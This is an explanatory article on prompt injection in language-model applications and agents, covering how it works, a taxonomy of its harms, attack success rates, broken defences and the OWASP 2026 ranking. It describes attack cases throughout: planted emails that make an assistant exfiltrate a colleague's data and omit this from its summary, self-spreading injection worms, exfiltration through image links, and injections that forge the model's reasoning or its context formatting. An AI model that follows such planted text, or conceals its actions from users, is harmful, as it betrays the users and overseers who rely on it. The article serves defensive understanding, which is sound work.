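# Why security teams treat prompt injection as a critical priority, and how they rank the harms it can cause

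## What prompt injection is and what harm it can do

Prompt injection is text, placed where a language model will read it, that makes an application do something its developer and user did not intend. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Companies build these models into search engines, customer-service bots, coding tools and office software. Injection is a weakness of those applications as much as of the models inside them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

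An injected instruction may expose a file, delete it, give a false answer to someone who asked for a summary, or make the service unusable. These harms affect different people, and a defence against one may not prevent another. A security team cannot learn these differences from a list that ranks prompt injection first among risks.

### How outside text steers an application

A language model has no direct access to a mailbox or the web. Each time an application needs output, its code assembles one block of text, called the context window, and passes it to the model. The context window contains the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, any documents the application has retrieved, and the results of any tools it has run.

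In 2022, an application could build a prompt simply by joining two strings. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the example of a translation service in which the developer writes a fixed line asking for a French translation and the code pastes the user's sentence beneath it. The day before Willison published this, Riley Goodside had shown that if the user entered an instruction instead, GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind many such services, followed it. GPT-3 did so even after Goodside added a warning to the developer's line that the text might contain tricks. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs it. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, credits a team at the firm Preamble with finding the problem earlier and reporting it privately to OpenAI in May 2022.

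Developers can now label the parts of a context window, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But the labels are also text in the context window. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). Any part of the context window can therefore change the output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models enforce no security boundary between the parts.

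Suppose an employee has a workplace assistant that can search her mail, open the documents she has access to and send messages in her name. A stranger sends her an email that mostly looks like routine follow-up on a project, but one paragraph is written for the assistant. It describes looking up a colleague's personal details and sending them to an outside address as a normal step in the work. The employee skims the email and moves on, and no harm has been done yet.

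The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her recent mail. The application puts the developer's instructions and her request into the context window, and the model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The application runs the search and adds the results to the context, including the stranger's email. The model then processes all of it together. If the planted paragraph takes effect, the model outputs a second tool request, for the colleague's details, and the application runs that too. On the third pass, the model outputs a request to send a message to the stranger. It then outputs an ordinary summary of the morning's mail, which might not mention the lookup or the message.

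The model only produces text, and the application's code acts on that text with the employee's access rights. An application in which the model can call tools and act over several steps is called an agent. Security engineers use an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C recommends thinking of language models as deputies that will always be confusable.

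OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the same path into a source, where an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous once the model is under that influence. An attacker needs both, and in the workplace assistant the source is incoming mail and the sink is the send function. The post also describes a real attack email like the stranger's, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. In tests against ChatGPT, it worked half the time when the user had made one particular broad request to research the day's mail. The share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal is called the attack success rate. As the example suggests, this rate depends on the combination of attack, user request and system, so it does not transfer easily from one combination to another.

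### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's attack on the translation prompt was direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types the text. The stranger's email is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text in content that the model later reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and listed ways to deliver it. An attacker can put the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, place it in a code package, or email it to the victim. The text can be invisible to a human reader. An attacker can also hide it in a snippet that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. This last method doesn't fit clearly into either kind, since the user pastes the text but a stranger wrote it.

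The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters mainly because it affects who is harmed. Someone who types an injection into a company's chatbot usually wants something that belongs to the company, such as its system prompt or internal data. With indirect injection, the victim can be a user who made a reasonable request.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own content rules, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling this "prompt injection." He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

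An early version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, and the later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking a form of injection. Willison's distinction between the two is more useful for thinking about harm. When the workplace assistant sends a colleague's address to a stranger, the message may be polite and break no content rule. It is wrong because nobody entitled to ask for it did so. An attacker can also combine the two techniques, as Greshake and colleagues did when they planted jailbreaking text to make Microsoft's Bing Chat summarise search results falsely.

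### One weakness, four harms

*CWE-1427*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the flaw only in terms of how an application builds its prompts. It treats the consequences separately, calling them "entirely contextual": a chatbot might produce a racial slur, and a system that feeds the model's output to a code interpreter might run the attacker's program.

OWASP's list of security risks for LLM applications does not strictly separate prompt injection from the harms it can cause. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, with unbounded consumption and misinformation further down. Prompt injection can lead to several of these other risks.

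Four harms cover most of what an injection can do. The table shows how each might follow from the stranger's email if the attacker had a different aim but exploited the same weakness. The last column uses the three traditional security properties: confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (nobody improperly alters information) and availability (people can use the system when they need it).

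| Harm | What happens | In the workplace assistant | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Information reaches someone not entitled to it | The assistant sends a colleague's home address to the stranger | Confidentiality |
| Unauthorized action | The application changes, sends, buys, deletes or runs something that nobody entitled to do so asked for | The assistant deletes a folder of contracts | Mostly integrity |
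| Deception of users | The application misleads the person relying on it | The summary gives the employee false bank details for a supplier | Integrity, at a stretch |
| Loss of availability | The application stops working, refuses, slows down or becomes too expensive to run | The assistant refuses to summarise any mail | Availability |

Exfiltration is the active form of data disclosure, in which the attacker gets the application to send the data out. It overlaps with unauthorized action, because nobody authorized the application to send the data. It makes sense to classify such cases by the damage. If an assistant sends a colleague's address to a stranger, the damage is that the stranger now has it, so the case counts as disclosure. If the assistant instead sends the finance department a forged payment order containing no secrets, the damage comes from the sending itself, so the case counts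 as unauthorized action.

### What researchers had shown by 2024

Greshake and colleagues drew up the first list of harms from indirect injection, in six categories: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. To test these harms, they built a mock assistant much like the one above. It could search the web, read the page the user had open, fetch web addresses, read and send email, look through an address book and keep notes between sessions. Its tools returned only prepared content, so these attacks touched no real system. They also tried attacks on Bing Chat and the coding tool GitHub Copilot.

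In one Bing Chat session, the planted text instructed the chatbot to learn the user's real name. The researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his plans for the day and learned that he was a journalist. It asked whether he wrote under his own name, and once it had the name, it offered him a link with a code made from it. The planted text had not specified any persuasion techniques or topics. In the mock assistant, an incoming email made the model look up the address book and forward the same injection to the contacts in it, so the email acted as a computer worm written in plain language. Another injection survived a reset because the assistant had saved it in its notes. The attack on Copilot was weaker, and was much less effective inside larger programs.

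These were demonstrations, and in some of them the researchers assumed that an earlier attack had already compromised the model. They show that each harm is possible, but not how often it would occur. Of the four harms, information gathering falls under data disclosure, intrusion is largely unauthorized action, and fraud and manipulated content are both deception of users. Some malware attacks are unauthorized actions, such as a worm that emails itself onward, and others are deception, such as a chatbot recommending a malicious download. Deception makes up much of the list, probably because a chatbot in early 2023 could do little besides search and talk.

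Rehberger, a security researcher, collected exploits that he had largely found and documented himself in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and others. He sorted them by the three properties, with eight scenarios under confidentiality, five under integrity and three under availability. In the most common flaw, the injected text gets the model to write an image link with private data in the web address. The application then loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported this flaw.

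Rehberger's examples of harm to integrity include a hidden instruction in a Google Docs file that made the writing assistant produce a scam message with a phone number to call. For availability, he describes an email that made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it, and a false entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it refuse all further answers. He also tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls, but it stopped after ten. He remarks that people discuss availability less often than the other two properties. His counts don't show how common each harm is, because they reflect what one researcher looked for.

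### Where the three properties stop fitting

Two of the eight scenarios that Rehberger lists under confidentiality are hard to recognise as confidentiality problems. In one, a web page caused a ChatGPT plugin to change private code repositories to public. In the other, a page got Claude Computer Use, a version of Anthropic's model that operates a computer, to download and run a program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Both put secrets at risk, but an attacker who controls a machine can also alter its files or switch it off, which the confidentiality label doesn't show. MITRE lists the execution of unauthorized commands under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds a fourth heading, access control, for attacks that gain privileges or assume someone's identity. The deleted folder in the table could go under availability as easily as integrity.

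Deception of users is the worse fit. Rehberger defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification" and puts phishing and scams there. In the Google Docs case, though, the harm comes from the user believing the message and making the call, not from any change to the user's document. *A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by defining integrity as the trustworthiness and accuracy of the model's output, so any false or biased answer counts as a breach.

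That definition is too broad and perhaps also too narrow. It would count a model's accidental error as an integrity failure, just like a planted lie, yet it may miss answers that mislead without containing a false sentence. Greshake and colleagues found that an injected model may be selective about which sources it shows, and a reader who sees only the favourable ones is deceived by accurate statements. The three properties describe the state of information and systems, whereas deception causes harm through what a person does next, such as paying an invoice or typing a password into an unrelated system.

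Rehberger acknowledges that some people find the triad incomplete. According to the OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST has its own version, which sorts attackers' goals by availability, integrity or privacy and adds misuse violations for generative AI. That addition is more useful for classifying jailbreaks than cases where an assistant deceives its own user.

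### Two meanings of social engineering

Social engineering usually means manipulating a person into handing something over or doing something unwise. In writing on prompt injection, the term has two meanings, one that applies to the start of an attack and one that applies to its end.

OpenAI calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, using the term for a technique aimed at the model. Its 2026 post reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly include a plausible business context and claims of authorization, whereas earlier ones simply gave an order. The stranger's email is an example. "Social engineering" can also mean a harm to a person, and OWASP lists it beside data exfiltration as a possible result of an injection. In a simple case from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, an attacker plants an instruction in a forum thread, someone asks an application to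 summarise the thread, and the summary sends that reader to a phishing site. "Deception of users" is the clearer name for this harm.

Persuasive wording in an injection and deception of the user can occur separately or together. A persuasive email can get an assistant to leak a file without fooling any human, and a blunt hidden command can make the assistant produce a convincing lie. Both can also appear in one attack, as with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Rehberger describes and that Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email carried the injection, Copilot searched the user's inbox for sensitive material, and its answer included a link with that material encoded in invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link, so the attack depended on deceiving her, but the resulting harm was data disclosure.

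## The case that prompt injection is critical because models cannot reliably refuse it

The main argument for treating prompt injection as critical is that nobody knows how to remove it. A security team can usually fix an ordinary web flaw by changing the code. It can make a prompt injection attack less likely to work, but some chance of success remains as long as the application reads text from outside. The part of this argument about how language models process text has hardly changed since 2025, but attack success rates have changed a lot.

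### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In December 2025 David C made the argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, because he had noticed that many security professionals assume the two flaws are alike. SQL injection, the older flaw, arises when a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command written in SQL.

Parameterised queries fix this. The developer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, and the website sends the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. By then the database engine has a complete command, so it treats the value as a string of characters to look up, even if the string is valid SQL. The fix works because a database executes instructions but only stores or compares data. David C says the cures for other old flaws enforce the same separation, and gives the example of a feature of ARM processors that tags each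 region of memory with its purpose.

A language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts each token from all the text before it, so the developer's instructions and a stranger's email feed into the same prediction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the developer has nowhere to put the CV where the model would be unable to act on that line. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks. He describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

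He concludes that prompt injection may never be curable in the way SQL injection was, and that security teams should treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after every reasonable precaution. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" the attack, and puts more weight on limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds. He also worries that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most applications with similarly little understanding of the risk.

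The argument shows that a model gives no guarantee of refusing planted text, but not how often it will fail. A developer could in principle train a model to almost never follow such text, even though the model would still lack the kind of internal boundary a database has. Whether prompt injection is critical therefore also depends on how much risk remains and how hard it is for an attacker to exploit.

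### OpenAI's concession, and the problem of detecting a lie

Two weeks after the NCSC post, OpenAI made a similar concession about its own product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser whose agent views web pages and clicks and types as the user would. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved,'" much like scams and social engineering on the web. The statement is more credible because a company selling a browser agent has a commercial reason to say the opposite. OpenAI was still optimistic that it could reduce the real-world risk by finding attacks early and responding fast.

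According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI looks for prompt injections by using an attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to write them. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of what the agent did, and the attacker revises the injection. In one attack it discovered, an email sits in the user's inbox until she asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent then reads the email and sends her chief executive a resignation letter. After the security update, the agent noticed this attempt and asked the user what to do.

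In March 2026, OpenAI gave a second reason to doubt that a clean fix is coming: as models got better at ignoring obvious commands, attackers switched to text that fits the situation. The email that worked in 50% of tests described the outside address as a compliance system. The user had also asked for deep research on that day's emails, covering every source on her new employee process, so an email about employee records looked like part of the task.

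Many vendors recommend a filter in front of the agent that sorts incoming text into malicious and harmless. Catching this email would require knowing whether the compliance system exists and whether the company uses it, and neither is clear from the wording. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C points out that attackers can get past filters that block known phrases, because they can reword an attack in endless ways.

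That 50% rate is for one attack and one request, and OpenAI reports in its post that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. A separate check on outgoing data stops some of the rest. OpenAI therefore claims only that some attacks get through, and that those are the ones a filter is least likely to catch.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Published results for some defences show attack success rates close to zero, which someone could cite against the structural argument. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and firms, tested whether such results hold up for twelve defences. Ten deal with prompt injection and two mainly with jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had measured their defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or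 against generic attack software not adapted to how the defence worked.

Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose some text, try it on the defended system, score the result and revise. In the search version, a language model suggests mutations to the more promising texts, as in artificial evolution. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model changes in response to its scores. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

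| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks off trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%; as low as 1% with fixed attacks |
| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%; 2% with fixed attacks |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
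| Hidden test (MELON) | Runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and looks for tool calls that recur | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Many of the winning injections looked harmless. Some presented the attacker's task as a routine step needed to fulfil the user's request, which defeats a defence that reminds the model of that request. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

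The researchers deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how much computing that took, so these percentages don't estimate how often attacks on a company would succeed. Against the filters, the search attack also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing a workplace assistant would not get. But the human contestants succeeded with only limited information. Nasr and colleagues also concede that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

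The study rules out the easiest reply to the NCSC, which was to cite a defence's low score on a fixed list of attacks as evidence that developers could add the missing distinction between instructions and data. For the twelve defences studied, low scores mostly reflected weak tests. The study does not prove that every future defence will fail, and none of the twelve works by restricting what the agent may do once an attack has fooled it.

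### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest that tested models without added defences. The security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran it in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a shopping assistant or a medical-records agent. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every type of violation tested.

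Indirect injection, which uses planted text, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. A session could include several attempts, which is presumably why both rates are higher than the 3.4% that the raw totals give. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One try succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries brought the success rate close to 100% for most models.

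Those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which covered 13 later models and set a harder task. Contestants could only plant text, and in 32 of the 41 scenarios they had to make the agent take a harmful action and also write a final answer that gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

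The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants were not running out of ideas by the end.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, since contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But the bound covers only single-turn attacks, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt as a conversation goes on.

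### Success rates in the models of 2026

Since then the developers have reported large improvements. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). Attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

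OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests. Against OpenAI's automated attacker, the model's failure rate on indirect injections was 0.21%, down from 3.77% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%.

Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% for Opus 5 can't safely be compared, because published rates vary even for the same model. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% within 15 attempts on what appears to be the same benchmark, where OpenAI's card gives it 27.0%. The two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings. Claude Opus 4.5 is an even clearer case, with at least three published rates for a single attempt that differ only in the quality of the attacks. It failed 0.5% of the time across everything the contestants of Dziemian and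 colleagues tried, and 2.5% of the time when the researchers replayed attacks that had already beaten some model. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of "very strong" attacks, the rate was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The kind of application matters at least as much. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

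Those safeguards can account for most of the protection. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8, working as a browser agent, followed planted instructions in 31.5% of attempts on its own and 0.5% with safeguards. A company that buys access to a model and builds its own agent should find out which figure applies to it.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker can try more than once, and an email costs almost nothing to send. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, a figure that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. It makes a convenient example. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another, then all of *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

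1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 emails. At the 0.2% rate reported for Opus 5, 100 emails would give about an 18% chance, and an even chance would take 347, about five times as many as at 1%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The next table checks this by comparing the formula's predictions, based on the single-attempt rate, with testers' published results.

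| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
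| Claude Opus 5, indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, most of all when there are many attempts. The likely reason is that the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% success over 100 attempts, but the attacks would succeed in only about 10% of scenarios. Any such variation between targets makes the actual rate lower than the formula predicts from the average. The 63% figure therefore overstates the risk for a randomly chosen target but far understates it for anyone running the easy one, where an attack is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

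But an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study did. An attacker who finds text that works can also reuse it on the next target with better odds than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, although an average attempt on Opus 4.5 worked once in 200. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, but attackers can do much of this on their own accounts, where the target company won't see the failures.

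Independence also fails when one attacker sends the same text to many people. If a hundred employees use the same assistant and each receives the same email, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of successes is still one. But in the extreme case where all the assistants behave identically, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that everybody is. A security team might reasonably worry more about that risk than about single failures that happen regularly.

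### Whether falling rates answer the argument

The most direct objection is that developers are solving the problem in practice, whatever the theory implies. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's statement seven months earlier that the problem might never be fully solved. OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well for the tests to be informative.

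The objection is strong against anyone who treats a successful attack as nearly certain. That was a fair description of many agents in early 2025, but not of a well-protected agent running on the best models of 2026. The objection is weaker against the NCSC's claim, which was about guarantees. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the result would be compatible with up to about 2.3% of those situations being vulnerable (the usual 95% upper limit). Real attackers also look for the situations that testers missed rather than choosing them at random.

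The published rates also probably make the models look somewhat more resistant than they are. OpenAI trains its models against its automated attacker and tests them internally with the same attacker's attacks, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker's style. Gray Swan's curated attacks come from earlier contests, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against older attacks. Still, Astra improved on the outside benchmark as well as on OpenAI's own, and the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is too large to dismiss as an artefact of training.

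Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded that the model family and its training matter more. An organisation running an older or cheaper model, or an agent without the developer's safeguards, cannot assume that the latest figures apply to its system.

As attack success rates fall, the risk therefore depends more on how much untrusted text an agent reads. A 0.2% rate poses little risk to a person who asks an agent to summarise a few trusted pages a day, but a company whose agents read thousands of outside messages a day should expect some planted text to work eventually, if attackers send it. These tests don't show whether attackers do, so that evidence has to come from the incident record.

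### Whether the comparison with scams misleads

The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and haste, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the product that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users and makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks, since people do too and still use the internet. The article cites Opus 4.5 falling for attacks more than three times in ten, but that appears to be the rate for ten attempts. The rate for one attempt was 4.7%.

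The Decoder's criticism doesn't weaken the structural argument, because it agrees that the flaw lies in how language models work and may be permanent. But it is partly right about the conclusion people might draw from the comparison. OpenAI advised Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, which asks customers to make up for a weakness in the product. OpenAI's March 2026 post draws a different lesson from the same comparison. A company that lets support staff issue refunds caps the refunds because it expects some customers to lie. OpenAI recommends that developers put similar limits on agents, which leaves the responsibility with whoever builds the system.

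The comparison also describes only some of the attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the technique with the highest success rate was to insert text that imitates the model's own reasoning, as if it had already considered the request and approved it. Another that worked well against both Claude and GPT models was to forge the formatting that separates parts of the context window. A con artist can't use either technique on a person, although other successful techniques, such as promising rewards or threatening punishment, are common in fraud. The forged formatting fits the NCSC's account better than OpenAI's because it blurs the line between instructions and data, and it isn't obvious that getting better at spotting lies would stop it.

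Prompt injection also differs from a con in scale, which makes the comparison too reassuring. A con artist has to win over each victim separately, and people vary much more than copies of a model do. Even different models share weaknesses. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in the contest between 44% and 81% of the time.

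## The case that it is ranked too high, and what the incident records show

A sceptic can accept every published attack success rate and still argue that security teams rank prompt injection too high. On this view, recorded incidents are few, many injections could do little damage even if they worked, and effort spent on them leaves less for more common failures.

The best evidence on incidents comes from OWASP's work on its 2026 list, which compared a vote of practitioners with thousands of recorded incidents. OWASP ranked prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten based on the incidents alone.

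An injection may do little damage in a simple application. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses the shop's public web pages to answer questions, holds no customer records and can't call any tools. If someone types an injection that makes it swear, only that person sees the result. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the software firm Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that a manipulated chatbot can produce an embarrassing response, while a manipulated agent can take harmful action.

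Despite its title, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) includes examples of more common failures. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, carried a backdoor for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. A team that updated during those hours installed the malicious code, however well its model resisted planted text. In another case, the publisher of a package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions and then added one line that sent data out.

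The article's claim that injection connects most agent incidents is based on OWASP's separate top ten for agents, which links prompt injection to six of its ten categories. Those are categories where an injection could contribute to a failure, but the list doesn't count how many failures began with an injection.

Most of the people whose claims are used to argue that prompt injection is ranked too high don't reach that conclusion themselves. Pickerill also says that nobody has solved prompt injection. Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, disputes part of OWASP's ranking, but he objects to the third entry, excessive agency, which covers applications with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need. He argues that an agent needs wide powers to find and repair its own security gaps.

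### How far the arguments about damage and effort go

The shop's chatbot is harmless because it has no data or tools and because nobody else relies on what it says. If it summarised customer reviews for other shoppers, a planted review could mislead them without any special access. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the list, makes the same point about invented summaries, which can do harm without permissions or tool calls if a reader believes them.

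Applications as limited as the shop's chatbot are also becoming less typical. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most language-model applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first wrote its list, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. His firm sells access controls, so he has an interest in this claim, but the direction of change is hard to dispute.

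The argument about wasted effort depends on which defences a team buys. A filter that searches incoming text for injections does nothing about a model's own mistakes. Limiting permissions helps with both, because an agent that can't delete the contracts folder can't do so by accident either. Eric reviewed the recommended defences for all ten OWASP entries and found that those for six entries, including prompt injection, rely on the same few measures: giving an application only the access it needs, checking authorization outside the model, and checking output at the point where something acts on it. Dave Hayes, of the login-software firm FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach.

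The sceptic has a good argument against spending most of the budget on detecting injections, but a much weaker one against containing them, because containment also protects against failures that the sceptic considers more common. Maccherone doubts even the case for containment, because he expects companies to respond with more approval gates and thinks nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when it differs on every run.

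### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of the list relied on votes from hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it by type of risk. The classifiers sorted the 6,639 records (86%) that had enough detail.

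The vote counted for 75% of the result and the incident record for 25%. The project leads chose this split because, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, compares the vote with the record for several entries. The table shows the most relevant ones.

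| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the record |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agree |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Practitioners' concern about cost drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the record |

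An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw found in a product, whether or not anyone used it to cause harm. The incident data therefore mixes actual damage with flaws that researchers reported before they caused any. Advait Patel, an engineer who leads another OWASP project, overstated what the data shows when he told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incident data shows what has caused real harm. Vulnerability databases also mainly cover widely installed products, so an attack that tricks one company's own customer-service agent may never appear in them.

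### Whether the weights produce the published order

According to ReversingLabs, the project leads say the balance between the vote and the incident record determines every final rank. OWASP (2026) gives no formula in its announcement of the list, but trying the obvious formulas shows how much of the ranking the weights can explain.

The simplest formula is a weighted average of positions. If an entry came in position *V* in the vote and position *D* in the incident record, its score would be

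0.75*V* + 0.25*D*,

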